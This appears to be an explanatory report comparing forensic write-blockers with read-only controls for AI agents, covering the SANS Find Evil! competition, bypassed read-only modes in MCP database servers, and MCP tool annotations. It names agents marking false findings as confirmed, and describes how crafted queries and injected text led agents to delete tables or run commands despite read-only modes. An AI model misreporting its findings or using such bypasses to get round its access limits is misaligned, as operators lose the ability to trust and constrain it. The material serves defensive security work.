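The audit trail is harder to provide for a live system. An independent examiner can image a seized disk again and compare the hashes, but cannot recapture memory that has since changed. They can only check the record of how the first examiner captured it and repeat the analysis on the saved copy.

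Williams applies the same approach to data on a remote server that investigators cannot image. A competent person may access it directly, subject to the law of the country where the data is held. The guide also says that only trained staff should access a running computer. It allows investigators to limit an examination to what is proportionate if they can justify the decision and record their reasons.

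The guide is still in use, although ACPO disbanded in 2015 and the National Police Chiefs' Council replaced it. Forensic Control (2026), a company that sells forensic services, wrote in April that no later guidance had formally superseded it and that its four principles remained the usual standard in UK case law. An online library for police officers lists the guide by ACPO (2012) as "live" and records that a national board reviewed it in March 2021 and found it dated but still relevant. Horsman, however, asks in *ACPO principles for digital evidence* whether the principles remain wholly valid after years of technical change without regular evaluation.

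In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* came into force on 2 October 2025 and sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal investigations. According to Digital Forensics Magazine (2026), it has a section on digital forensics. Its general requirements cover staff competence, the testing of methods, control over changes to tools, and what a laboratory does when something goes wrong. They apply to the whole process, whether or not the examiner can use a write-blocker.

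The law in most countries does not mention write-blockers, and *Write Blockers in Forensics* (Afonin, 2026) found no general law that requires one. Courts and accreditation bodies expect examiners to show that they preserved the evidence, and using a tested write-blocker is the easiest way to do so. An examiner who could not use one has to show this another way.

### Copies and redirected writes

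Copying the original means examiners have to touch it less often. SWGDE recommends verifying the first image, storing it, and then making a working copy for the analysis. If someone damages the working copy, or Linux replays a journal on it, the examiner can make another from the stored image. But the image may be incomplete. SWGDE notes that damaged sectors and hidden areas can prevent a tool from reading everything on a disk, and verifying the image may not cover what the tool could not read.

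Sometimes an examiner wants to see a computer as the suspect saw it, with its programs running. An operating system has to write to its disk to run normally. If a write-blocker blocks those writes but reports success, the system may later try to read the new data and get the old data instead.

Some forensic devices avoid this by redirecting writes to separate storage. Suppose the suspect's computer writes to sector 500. The device saves the new data in its own storage and returns that version whenever the computer reads sector 500 again. Unchanged sectors still come from the original disk. The computer can start up, create files and run programs as usual without any writes reaching the original disk. Afterwards, the examiner can discard the saved writes and start again from the original state.

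A redirecting device protects only the disk behind it. If the suspect's computer is online, it may send an email or delete a file from cloud storage, and the device cannot stop either action because neither passes through the disk's cable. Staging works similarly for agents.

### Deciding to make a change

Suppose investigators find a laptop switched on, with its encrypted disk unlocked. An examiner decides that copying the files justifies the changes that working on the running laptop will cause, and notes the reasons and the time. The examiner then runs a trusted program from a USB stick, copies the memory, saves the encryption keys, copies the files while they are still readable, and hashes each copy. After that, the examiner shuts the laptop down and images its disk through a write-blocker. The laptop may now contain traces of the USB stick and the program, but another examiner can use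 the notes to distinguish them from the suspect's activity.

When examiners cannot avoid a write, they rely on a competent person who keeps the change small, a record that explains its effects, and a copy for the rest of the work. The record is probably the easiest of these to provide for an agent. A program outside the model can log every tool call, as long as the agent cannot edit the log. Competence is harder to provide. An agent can explain a deletion when asked, but the explanation may be wrong, and a court or an employer would still want a person to answer for the deletion.

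Examiners work without a write-blocker only occasionally, and the effects are usually minor, such as an altered date or a trace of a program. An agent with permission to write may make hundreds of changes in an hour, any of which could delete a customer's account. A log would show when the account was deleted, but the company would need a backup to restore it.

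## AI agents that examine forensic evidence

A forensic examiner reads evidence and reports on it, so an agent can do much of the job without changing anything it examines. In 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, ran a competition called Find Evil!, which gave teams from 15 April to 15 June to build an agent that could investigate a hacked computer by itself. Judges then attacked the entries to see whether they could make an agent alter the evidence. This is probably the most direct application of the write-blocker's rule to agents so far.

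### Protocol SIFT

Every team had to extend Protocol SIFT, an experimental system created by Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief AI officer. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee explains that the system uses MCP to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of more than 200 forensic programs. An examiner might ask the agent to look for hidden processes in a copy of a computer's memory. The agent runs two programs that list processes in different ways, finds a process that appears in only one list, and checks whether that process is connected to the internet. Lee says this work used to take 90 minutes and now takes 12.

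Lee's main safeguard is that the model directs the work while established forensic programs produce the evidence. The model can run a program that extracts a file's text and then interpret the result, but it is not allowed to summarize the file's raw bytes itself, because it might report something that isn't there. The system logs each prompt, the program that ran and its full output.

The SANS Institute states in its own description of Protocol SIFT that the system is not admissible in court and that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness. This contradicts the subtitle of Lee's article, which promises "court-admissible evidence". When it launched the competition, the SANS Institute (2026) also admitted that the system "hallucinates more than the team would like", meaning that it reports things the evidence does not support.

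### The design most finalists used

The competition rules in *The Speed Problem* distinguish prompt-based guardrails from architectural ones. A prompt-based guardrail is an instruction to the model not to change the evidence, while an architectural guardrail blocks the change even if the model attempts it. Teams could use either, but those that relied on instructions had to document what happened when the model ignored them. The page for one entry, *Agentic-DART*, advertises its design as "architecture-first, not prompt-first".

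Most finalists chose architectural protection, and their designs had four main parts:

- The operating system mounts the evidence read-only.
- The agent gets a fixed set of typed tools, which accept only inputs of a declared kind, such as a date or a number.
- The agent has no general shell in which to type commands of its own.
- A program outside the model logs every tool call.

Removing the shell matters most. An agent with a shell can run any command, including one that deletes a disk image, and an enforcement point would have to predict each command's effect from its text. The rules suggest replacing the shell with narrow functions such as `extract_mft_timeline()`, which builds a timeline from the index that Windows keeps of its files. The agent cannot use this function to delete anything. Together, the functions form an allow-list, because the agent can perform only the operations for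 which the team has built a tool. The rules describe a purpose-built server of this kind as the soundest design and the most work.

Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no security background, won with an agent called Mulder. According to its project page, *mulder* (Evans, 2026), the agent has more than 140 typed operations. Evans disabled all of Claude Code's built-in tools, including those for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages. The agent therefore cannot open a file without it being logged, and its tools give it no network access.

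The third-placed entry, Camel, is more flexible. Its agent writes short programs from approved forensic functions, and Camel runs these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The agent can combine functions in ways the team did not foresee, but nobody can list every program it might write, so protecting the evidence depends more on the sandbox.

Even Mulder's read-only mount is weaker than a hardware write-blocker. Docker runs programs in isolated containers. Mulder's Docker instructions mount the evidence folder read-only, but they also start the container in privileged mode, which removes much of that isolation. A malicious file in the evidence might exploit a flaw in a forensic program and bypass the read-only mount, even though the agent itself has no tool for doing so.

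### Trying to make the agents alter evidence

The organiser's results announcement, *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (SANS Institute, 2026), reports that 4,413 people registered and 291 teams submitted working code, of which 123 qualified as finalists. Ninety practising incident responders, who investigate and contain attacks, carried out 1,775 evaluations, about 14 for each finalist.

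SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes three rounds of judging. The judges first ran the agents on real case data, then attacked the safeguards. In the third round, before naming any winners, they reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the original data.

In the second round, the judges tried to tamper with the evidence directly and used two common kinds of attack. In path traversal, the attacker writes a file path that leads out of the folder a tool is supposed to use. In command injection, the attacker hides a command inside an input that should contain only data. Both are sensible tests of typed tools because the tools run other programs for the agent, which has no shell. A tool that checks its inputs badly could make one of those programs write to the evidence.

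Almost every finalist blocked the attempts to change the evidence, but the SANS Institute does not report how many finalists let a change through, or how. Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, blocked all 14 destructive attempts, and the hash of the evidence was the same afterwards. The SANS Institute does not explain what those attempts were or who made them. As in NIST's operational tests of write-blockers, the matching hash shows only that these attempts failed.

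The announcement also credits the fourth-placed entry, called FindEvil like the competition, with "98.6 percent recall across a 552-attack test harness", without defining recall or describing the misses. The figure probably refers to how many attacks the agent recognized, because recall usually means the share of the things present that a detector finds, and SANS lists a separate suite of 102 security tests. But the figure appears in the same sentence as a description of how FindEvil enforces read-only access, so it could instead refer to attempts to get past that protection. If each attack counts equally, about eight were missed, which might be a good result for an investigator but would be a bad one for a write-blocker.

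According to the SANS Institute, FindEvil's team found two flaws in the agent's safeguards while building it, fixed them and published the fixes. Even a typed, read-only design can therefore have flaws and has to be checked for them.

Nearly all these results come from SANS, which organized the competition, selected the judges' published comments and now distributes the top entries with its own workstation. The judges had no established test to follow. According to the SANS Institute (2026), they devised their own methods, and several wrote programs to check the entries. Manufacturers of write-blockers, by contrast, can look up NIST's test cases in advance. The finalists were also a selected group, since more than half of the submissions failed to meet the entry requirements.

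The main result is still believable because the design should produce it. An agent with no tool for changing evidence can change it only by finding a flaw in a tool or in the underlying system. But the result held for "almost every" finalist, not all, and the judges could try only the attacks they thought of.

### Why the forensic rule works here

These agents can finish their work without writing to the evidence. Mulder, for example, saves its reports and case databases in a separate folder and leaves the evidence in place. The enforcement point can therefore refuse every request to change the evidence, as a write-blocker does, without hindering the investigation.

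The evidence is also easier to protect than a company's live systems. It is usually disk images, memory captures and saved logs, so examiners can check it with hashes and replace a damaged working copy.

The rule is harder to apply to other parts of incident response. The competition's rules suggested that a team might have an agent collect data from a remote computer while it was running, which can change the computer. Responders also have to stop an attack, perhaps by disconnecting a computer or disabling a stolen account, and both actions are writes. An agent with Mulder's tools might identify the stolen account, but someone else would have to disable it.

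Read-only tools do not keep the evidence confidential. The model often runs on another company's servers, which receive whatever the tools return. A commenter on Lee's article worried about this because log files may contain a client's sensitive information.

### False findings

An agent that cannot change the evidence can still misreport it. A wrong finding could lead investigators to pursue an innocent employee even if the disk image is unchanged. A sample Mulder report, *Executive Summary*, contains a statement that the analysis ran through a read-only server. It also lists seven findings, all marked as confirmed. The server is a reason to trust that the evidence is intact, but readers still have to check the findings.

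The SANS Institute stated that the judges could concentrate on thoroughness because fabrication was "effectively ruled out". This is plausible if fabrication means citing evidence that does not exist. Each finding in Mulder must include the ID of a logged tool call, and the server rejects any finding that cites a call that never happened. But an agent can still misread the output of a real call. The page for *witness*, another forensic agent, gives examples such as swapping digits in an internet address, or mistaking a harmless driver from the program that copied the memory for a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence).

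The judges' published comments describe errors of this sort. One entry withdrew four of its own false positives, and Protocol SIFT++ withdrew a rootkit finding that it had confirmed. The SANS Institute presents these corrections as a strength, but they also show that an agent can mark a false finding as confirmed despite its safeguards. Agents also miss evidence. A judge who ran Mulder on a test disk image reported that it found 119 of 143 traces of the intrusion, or 83%.

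Evans has published more systematic results from running Mulder on a NIST practice case about leaked company data. The case has a 20-item answer key. Each of three models ran the case three times with the same evidence, prompts and tools. The table gives the median for each model, with the range in parentheses.

| Model | Stated the exact fact | Found at least related evidence | Made a claim that the key contradicts |
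|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (45–50) | 95% (90–95) | 10% (5–10) |
| Kimi K3 | 35% (35–50) | 90% (80–95) | 20% (20–25) |
| GLM-5 | 20% (20–25) | 75% (75–90) | 20% (10–25) |

Even the best of the three typically stated only nine of the 20 facts exactly, although it found something relevant to almost all of them. Three other models scored at most 5%. The read-only tools protected the evidence equally well with every model, but the quality of the findings depended heavily on the model. Newer models may well do better, but results on a new case could be worse, because this is a single case with a public answer key that the models may have seen in training.

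The entries used several methods to catch false findings. In Protocol SIFT++, a second agent, the Skeptic, reruns the forensic tools and tries to refute the first agent's findings. Mulder spends one phase of each investigation looking for evidence against its own account. When TRUDI, which came second, received a briefing that contained planted clues, it searched the evidence for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing.

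According to its page, *witness* checks findings with an ordinary program rather than a second model, because someone can talk a second model out of a correct refutation. The program accepts a finding only if the cited output contains what the finding claims. This works well for catching a wrong digit in an address. It probably helps less with interpretation, because the output may correctly name a driver without showing whether the driver is malicious.

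Prompt injection makes false findings more likely, since the suspect or the intruder may have written some of the text the agent reads. A planted sentence cannot make a read-only agent delete a file, but it might cause the agent to describe the file as harmless. TRUDI's misleading briefing was a related test, but SANS's list of attacks for the second round does not include instructions hidden in the evidence.

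SANS still expects a person to validate the findings. The separate frameworks it introduced in October 2026 for using AI in forensics and in incident response both emphasize independent validation and human oversight, according to *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026). Mulder made 773 tool calls in one investigation of 11 computers, and an examiner who reviewed them all would lose much of the time the agent had saved. Lee acknowledges not knowing how to keep an investigation forensically sound when the agent works faster than a person can follow.

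Citations make part of the review quicker. The sample report's seven findings came from 292 tool calls, and a reviewer can go straight to the calls each finding cites. Evidence the agent overlooked is harder to find, because there is no finding to start from. Mulder lists the applicable tools it never ran and the sources it never cited, but a reviewer still has to decide whether any of them matter.

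## Read-only modes in database servers for agents

Mulder and most of the other forensic agents use narrow tools that each do one job. An agent that answers questions about a company's sales usually needs more freedom, because nobody can build a separate tool for every question a manager might ask. Many such agents instead have a general tool that accepts any request in SQL, the standard database language, so the same tool can count last week's orders or delete them.

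Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that in ordinary software, programmers normally write most of a query in advance and let the user control only some parts of it. When an agent writes the whole query, a read-only mode has to handle text that nobody has seen before.

### How a query reaches the database

Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an agent how many orders arrived last week. The agent writes a query that begins with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, and passes it to an MCP server. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes what typically happens next. The MCP server logs in to the database with a username and password from its own configuration. It extracts the query from the tool call and sends it over that connection. The database checks whether the account has permission to run the query, and the result goes back to the agent.

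The database can normally identify only the account that sent the query. It has no information about the agent, the manager, or the operator's plan to use the server only for reports. If the account has permission to delete tables, the database will carry out a deletion like any other authorized request.

An operator can enforce read-only access in three places:

- **The query's text.** The MCP server examines the text before sending it on, for example by looking at the first word or searching for forbidden ones.
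- **The transaction.** A transaction is a group of operations that a database handles as a unit. The MCP server opens a read-only transaction, runs the query inside it and then closes it.
- **The database account.** An administrator creates an account for the agent that can read certain tables but has no right to change them.

The table follows two queries through each control. One counts last week's orders, and the other deletes every order.

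| Control | Counting last week's orders | Deleting every order |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the text | The MCP server finds SELECT and no forbidden words, and sends the query on | The MCP server finds DELETE and returns an error, so the database never receives the query |
| Read-only transaction | The database runs the query | The database refuses to delete from a permanent table |
| Account without write rights | The account can read the orders table, so the database runs the query | The account has no right to delete from the table, so the database refuses |

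All three controls handle these two queries correctly, so a quick trial would not show which one an operator should trust. They differ on unusual queries. The text check relies on the MCP server's interpretation of SQL, which may be wrong. A read-only transaction relies on the database's interpretation, but protects the data only while the transaction stays open. The account's permissions apply to everything the MCP server does over the connection.

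### What PostgreSQL means by read-only

PostgreSQL is a widely used free database. Its documentation for version 18.2, PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, defines a read-only transaction by listing the commands that it disallows:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and MERGE, which change the rows of a table, and COPY FROM, which loads data into one, unless the table is temporary.
- All CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands, which make, change or remove tables and other objects.
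- COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE. GRANT and REVOKE change permissions, and TRUNCATE empties a table.
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, which run other commands, if the command they would run is on the list.

The documentation adds that this is a "high-level notion of read-only" and "does not prevent all writes to disk". For example, a query can still fill a temporary table. A forensic examiner could not accept such writes on a suspect's disk, and cannot rely on a read-only mount that replays a journal for the same reason. The shop probably wouldn't mind, because its orders stay the same.

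A more important limit for the shop is that the definition is a block-list. For instance, it disallows using COPY to load data into a permanent table but does not mention using it to export data.

An administrator can also make read-only the default for new transactions. According to the documentation, a later command can override that default for an individual transaction. The default therefore helps prevent accidental writes, but an attacker who controls a query's text may be able to turn it off.

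### The retired reference server

Anthropic, which introduced MCP, released a reference server for PostgreSQL in November 2024. The server used the second control. For each tool call, it opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query and then rolled the transaction back, which undoes any changes. PostgreSQL rejected a plain command to delete all the tables when Datadog's researchers sent one to the server.

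The server's design relied on each call containing a single SQL statement, but the software that passed the text to PostgreSQL accepted several at once. A crafted query could therefore get outside the read-only transaction, and in Datadog's demonstration, such a query deleted every table. PostgreSQL had enforced the transaction correctly, but the transaction did not cover everything in the call.

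An attacker would not need a database password. In Datadog's example, a chatbot uses the server to look up information for customers. A customer could paste the crafted query into the chat and ask the chatbot to run it.

A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Datadog found it independently and reported it with a patch in April 2025. The patch allows only one statement per call and discards the connection afterwards. Zed Industries, which had its own version of the server, applied the patch within days. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the server the same day, along with others it considered unready for production.

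But the correction never reached the package that people were installing. When Datadog published its study in August 2025, the latest release still had the flaw, and people and automated systems were downloading it about 21,000 times a week. Another 1,000 weekly downloads came from Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software containers. People clearly kept using the server after it was archived, though there may be fewer users than downloads because one company's automated builds may download a package many times.

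### The AWS server and its two bulletins

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes another MCP server for PostgreSQL, *awslabs.postgres-mcp-server*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, recorded 49,401 downloads of it in a month in late 2025. The server is read-only by default, and it enforced that mode with a block-list of words and patterns associated with changes to the database.

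AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed on 4 September 2026 that the block-list was incomplete in every version before 1.1.7. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability.) An attacker could change data despite the read-only mode by putting crafted SQL into content that a legitimate user later submitted through the server.

The independent article *CVE-2026-85787*, named after the flaw, compares the code before and after the fix. The old list blocked the usual command for changing a database setting but not a function that has the same effect. Some of these settings affect which rows an account can see, so changing one can weaken a protection the operator relies on without altering any stored order. NIST counts changing a drive's settings as a modifying operation, and this flaw is a good reason to treat database settings the same way.

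The second bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), followed on 9 September and describes a more serious failure in the same versions. A crafted query could run operating-system commands on the computer hosting the database, even with the server in its default read-only mode. This was possible only if the operator managed PostgreSQL themselves and had given the agent's account either superuser rights, which override almost all permission checks, or a specific right to run programs on the host.

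A read-only transaction might not have helped. It blocks a list of PostgreSQL commands that change tables, permissions and other parts of the database, but a program running on the host could delete files without using any of those commands.

Version 1.1.7, released on 25 June 2026, fixed both flaws. The first bulletin came about ten weeks later, so an operator who had not updated by then may have learned only in September that the read-only mode could fail. The independent article contains no claim that anyone had exploited the flaw.

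The new version's block-list is longer, but it can still fall out of date, as a block-list of disk commands can. SQL is harder to keep up with than ATA because PostgreSQL users can write their own functions and install extensions that add more, so nobody can compile a complete list of dangerous function names for every database.

### Similar failures in other servers

The flaws in these two servers are common. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarizes a July 2026 series by Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester (someone who looks for security flaws by attacking systems with permission). Hildebrand found ways around the read-only modes of 14 SQL servers for agents, including the official one for the MariaDB database. The failures fell into three broad classes:

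- The block-list was incomplete.
- The checker approved a query without noticing a further operation inside it.
- The MCP server inserted a tool's inputs directly into the SQL text, so an input that should have been only data could change what the query did.

Vivek adds that, in at least one case, a combination of flaws let an attacker run code on the database's host. The details of this account deserve some caution because it is second-hand, comes from the founder of a company that sells a competing service, and gives the wrong date for Datadog's study.

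The overall finding is easier to trust because Hildebrand has since reported a higher count. Hildebrand (2026) examined 19 servers and found weaknesses in 18, each within 30 minutes, according to the abstract of a September talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*. The abstract doesn't explain how Hildebrand chose the 19, so the failure rate may be lower among all such servers. The reported rate is still far worse than the record of the forensic tools that NIST tested.

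Other published reports show how a checker and a database can interpret the same text differently. ProxySQL, a program that relays queries between applications and their databases, offered agents a read-only query tool. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the tool checked the first word of the text and searched for forbidden phrases. It then sent the text over a connection that allowed several statements, so an approved query could include one that changed the database. Akamai, a network and security company, found that the checker in a server for the Apache Doris database examined only the first part of a query.

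AWS has had the same trouble with other databases. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) explains that the check in its server for MySQL could fail when a query contained comments, which are notes that programmers add to code. Its server for DocumentDB, which doesn't use SQL, had a similar flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) reports that some steps in a data-processing request can write their results to the database, and that the read-only mode failed to block them.

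*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) draws a general rule from a flaw in a server that worked with files. A check on a file path must use the same form of the path that the underlying tool will use. By the same rule, a SQL checker would have to interpret every query exactly as the database does. This is difficult because each kind of database has its own version of SQL, which an update may change.

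An allow-list also depends on correct interpretation of the query, since it can refuse an unapproved function only if the checker detects it. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for agents, has a restricted mode that checks the names of the functions in a query. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that version 0.3.0 did not check functions in one part of the query, so an attacker could read files that the mode should have protected. Forkast, a news site, reported that operators were advised to use this mode in production and that it was meant to make a separate read-only account unnecessary.

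### Why AWS recommends a restricted account

Both of AWS's PostgreSQL bulletins describe a dedicated account with only the necessary privileges as "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". The database checks the account's permissions against the operations and tables it identifies when it interprets the query to run it. A separate checker can interpret the same query differently from the database.

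Suppose the shop's agent receives a malicious instruction and sends a disguised deletion. The block-list misses it, and the query gets outside the read-only transaction. The database still rejects the query because the agent's account has no right to delete orders. AWS's MySQL bulletin calls the server's own read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and explains that the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

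AWS advises granting a read-only agent only the rights to connect, to use the groups of tables it needs, and to read from them. It also recommends setting the account's transactions to read-only and keeping the block-list as an extra safeguard. It warns operators not to connect the agent as a superuser, which can bypass rules about who sees which rows, read stored credentials and disconnect other users.

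The restricted account resembles a hardware write-blocker because both act late. The blocker intercepts commands after the examiner's software has produced them, and the database applies the account's permissions when it is about to carry out an operation. A text check acts earlier and has to predict what the database will do, like a program that reads an examiner's instructions and guesses which disk commands will follow.

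A write-blocker is separate from the disk it protects, while a restricted account relies on the database to protect itself. That protection could fail if the database's permission system has a flaw or an administrator grants the account an extra right. The account also limits only the connections that use it. If an agent finds an administrator's password in a file and can reach the database directly, it can bypass the restricted account by logging in with that password.

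### Moving the check closer to the database

Ma and colleagues built a system called MAP that comes closer to a separate blocker. It runs in the operating system and intercepts queries between the MCP server and the database. An operator limits each MCP server to reading data, reading and changing data, or full administration. MAP blocks any query that exceeds the limit, even if the database account would allow it.

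Ma and colleagues set up a reporting server that was only supposed to read data but had an administrator's credentials. Malicious text led it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. When they repeated the attack with MAP, the deletion failed, while an ordinary report still ran. They also ran MAP with 123 existing MCP servers, and the legitimate operations they tried continued to work. MAP added an average of 28 microseconds to each query and reduced the median number of queries per second by 13.6%.

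MAP still has to classify SQL, which it does by the first keyword. If it doesn't recognize that keyword, it treats the query as administrative, much as NIST treats an undefined disk command as modifying. But a query that starts with a harmless keyword and then makes a change would probably pass, as happened with ProxySQL. MAP also lets through messages in formats it does not support. Ma and colleagues intend MAP to work alongside the database's own permissions, which still apply to every query it allows.

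VillageSQL, a company that develops an extended version of MySQL, has moved the MCP server into the database. Levin (2026) explains in *Access MySQL over MCP with vsql-mcp* that the operator no longer needs a separate program that holds a database password, and that the rules for agents become database settings. This removes one place from which an attacker could steal a password, but it does not guarantee that the rules will classify every query correctly.

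### How operators set up accounts in practice

Many operators probably give agents more rights than they need. Ma and colleagues examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases and compared the privileges specified in each server's documentation with the operations in its code. For 207 of them (81.5%), the documentation specified more privileges than the code appeared to use. For 47, it explicitly specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those servers contained only commands for reading and adding data. For one server, a superuser account was recommended even though the code only read three tables of information about the database.

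The 81.5% may overstate the problem, because the comparison leaves out queries set only at runtime, and a server with a general query tool may need rights that cannot be identified from its code. The figures also describe the rights operators are told to grant in the documentation, and some operators may ignore those instructions. Even so, exploiting AWS's second flaw required either superuser rights or one particular extra right, and the instructions to use superuser accounts suggest that some operators met that condition.

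Ma and colleagues call creating a minimal account for each MCP server a "strong baseline", but it takes coordination. Someone has to decide what each server needs, create its account and keep the permissions up to date. Pasting in an existing login is easier, and several servers may then share one account. If a reporting server and a maintenance server use the same login, the database cannot give them different rights.

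A restricted account alone would not have stopped one user of the reference server from disrupting another's queries. The server reused its connections to PostgreSQL, so one user's query could change a setting that affected the next user. Datadog showed that an attacker with no right to change any table could set a time limit so short that other people's queries failed. The patch discards the connection after each call, which also removes the changed setting.

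A restricted account also cannot stop an agent from revealing data it has permission to read, which was part of the danger in the Supabase demonstration that Willison (2025) discussed. An administrator can reduce that risk by not giving the account access to tables the agent doesn't need.

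## Tools that label themselves read-only

A database can check every query against the permissions of the agent's account, but many other tools give the operator no such control. If an agent calls a tool on someone else's server, the application running the agent may have little information about the tool beyond its name, description and a label such as "read-only", all written by the tool's author. The web has used a similar label for decades, and in 2005 a Google product deleted people's data because it relied on that label.

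### Links that deleted pages

Each request a browser sends to a website uses a method defined by HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains that clicking a link sends a GET request, which fetches information, while submitting a form can send a POST request. HTTP defines GET as "safe", or "essentially read-only", because the browser neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods* lists POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE as unsafe.

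HTTP doesn't enforce the distinction between requests that read data and requests that change it. A programmer can build a site that deletes a record when it receives a GET request, and by 2005 many sites worked that way, partly because a link was easier to add to a page than a form. Such links seldom caused trouble while they were behind a login page and only people clicked them.

Google Web Accelerator sped up browsing by requesting the pages behind a page's links before the user clicked them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a blog post of 6 May by the software company 37signals, describes how customers' pages in its Backpack service disappeared because the accelerator followed the "delete" links. The accelerator also bypassed the confirmation message, and requiring a login didn't help because the program had access to whatever the logged-in user saw. One reader commented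 that it had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another reported being unable to use webmail because it kept following the link to sign out.

Marissa Mayer of Google told eWeek that the company had tried to avoid this by making the accelerator skip links containing a question mark, because links that perform an action such as a deletion usually contain one. She conceded that this assumption might be wrong. The rule was in effect a block-list based on how a link was written, and it failed in much the same way as the block-lists in database servers.

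Readers of the 37signals post argued over who was to blame. Some blamed the sites, since a program should be able to rely on GET being safe. But the HTTP standard of the time stated only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve information. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that such standards formally define "SHOULD NOT" to allow exceptions where there is a good reason. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had considered a login page a good enough reason for an exception.

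Both sides had a point. The incident also shows why wrong labels can go unnoticed for years. A delete link that uses GET does no harm until a program assumes that GET requests are safe and follows the link automatically. 37signals solved the problem by making its server refuse any request that the accelerator had marked as made in advance, so the protection no longer depended on how the accelerator interpreted a link.

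### The four annotations

A March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard introduced labels called annotations. A server can attach four of them to each tool to describe the tool's behaviour. The table is based on the MCP project's account of them. A client here is the software that connects the agent's application to the server.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Answer assumed if it is missing | What a client might do |
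|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation step if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it? | Yes | Warn the user before running the tool |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
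| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with people or systems outside a closed domain? | Yes | Check the results for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious. A client that follows them has to assume that an unlabelled tool may change or destroy things.

The labels are harder to rely on, because a server can attach any label to its tools. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display name.

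The final standard was a compromise. It treats every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what the client knows about the server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification also includes a firm rule that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Unlike the HTTP rule on GET, which was addressed mainly to the people who built websites and allowed exceptions, this rule is addressed to the software that reads the label and allows no exception beyond the one for trusted servers.

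This answers Spahr-Summers's objection only in part, because the client must still decide which servers to trust. According to the MCP project, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. If a user installs a server for its weather forecasts, the client may therefore accept the labels on all its other tools, which the user has probably never looked at.

In practice, many applications don't use the labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace what 41 popular open-source applications and development kits do by default when a model calls an MCP tool. In 39 of them, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference. A large majority of these had no approval step, and the rest asked the user for approval regardless of the label. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, was the only one that based its decision on the labels, though the code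 editor VS Code skips its usual approval request if a tool is labelled read-only.

The standard's cautious defaults protect users only if an application acts on them. An unlabelled tool that deletes files may count as "potentially destructive" under the standard and still run without the application asking anyone first.

### What servers declare

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) mainly catalogues the ways an agent's actions can leave the outside world in a wrong state, but it also contains the largest count of annotations so far. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and contacted all 9,234 servers reachable over the internet. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total.

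They found that 26.0% of the tools carried none of the four annotations and 61.7% carried all four. A single publisher runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, every one with all four annotations. Without that publisher, the share of tools with no annotations rises to 47.2%.

Smaller studies found even more unlabelled tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers that users install on their own computers, and 195 ran. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the tools of 100 popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub.

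| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-accessible servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same servers without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random sample of locally installed servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but an agent's operator should expect many unlabelled tools. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had labelled all their tools, 122 had labelled none, and no server had labelled only some. An operator who allowed only tools labelled read-only would therefore block some servers completely, which is safe but inconvenient because it also blocks any harmless search tools they offer.

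Only 3.1% of the tools in the large census, or about 3,000, were labeled as able to make destructive changes. Removing the dominant publisher barely changes this figure. It may be low because few tools are destructive, since more than half were labeled read-only, or because developers of destructive tools tend not to label them.

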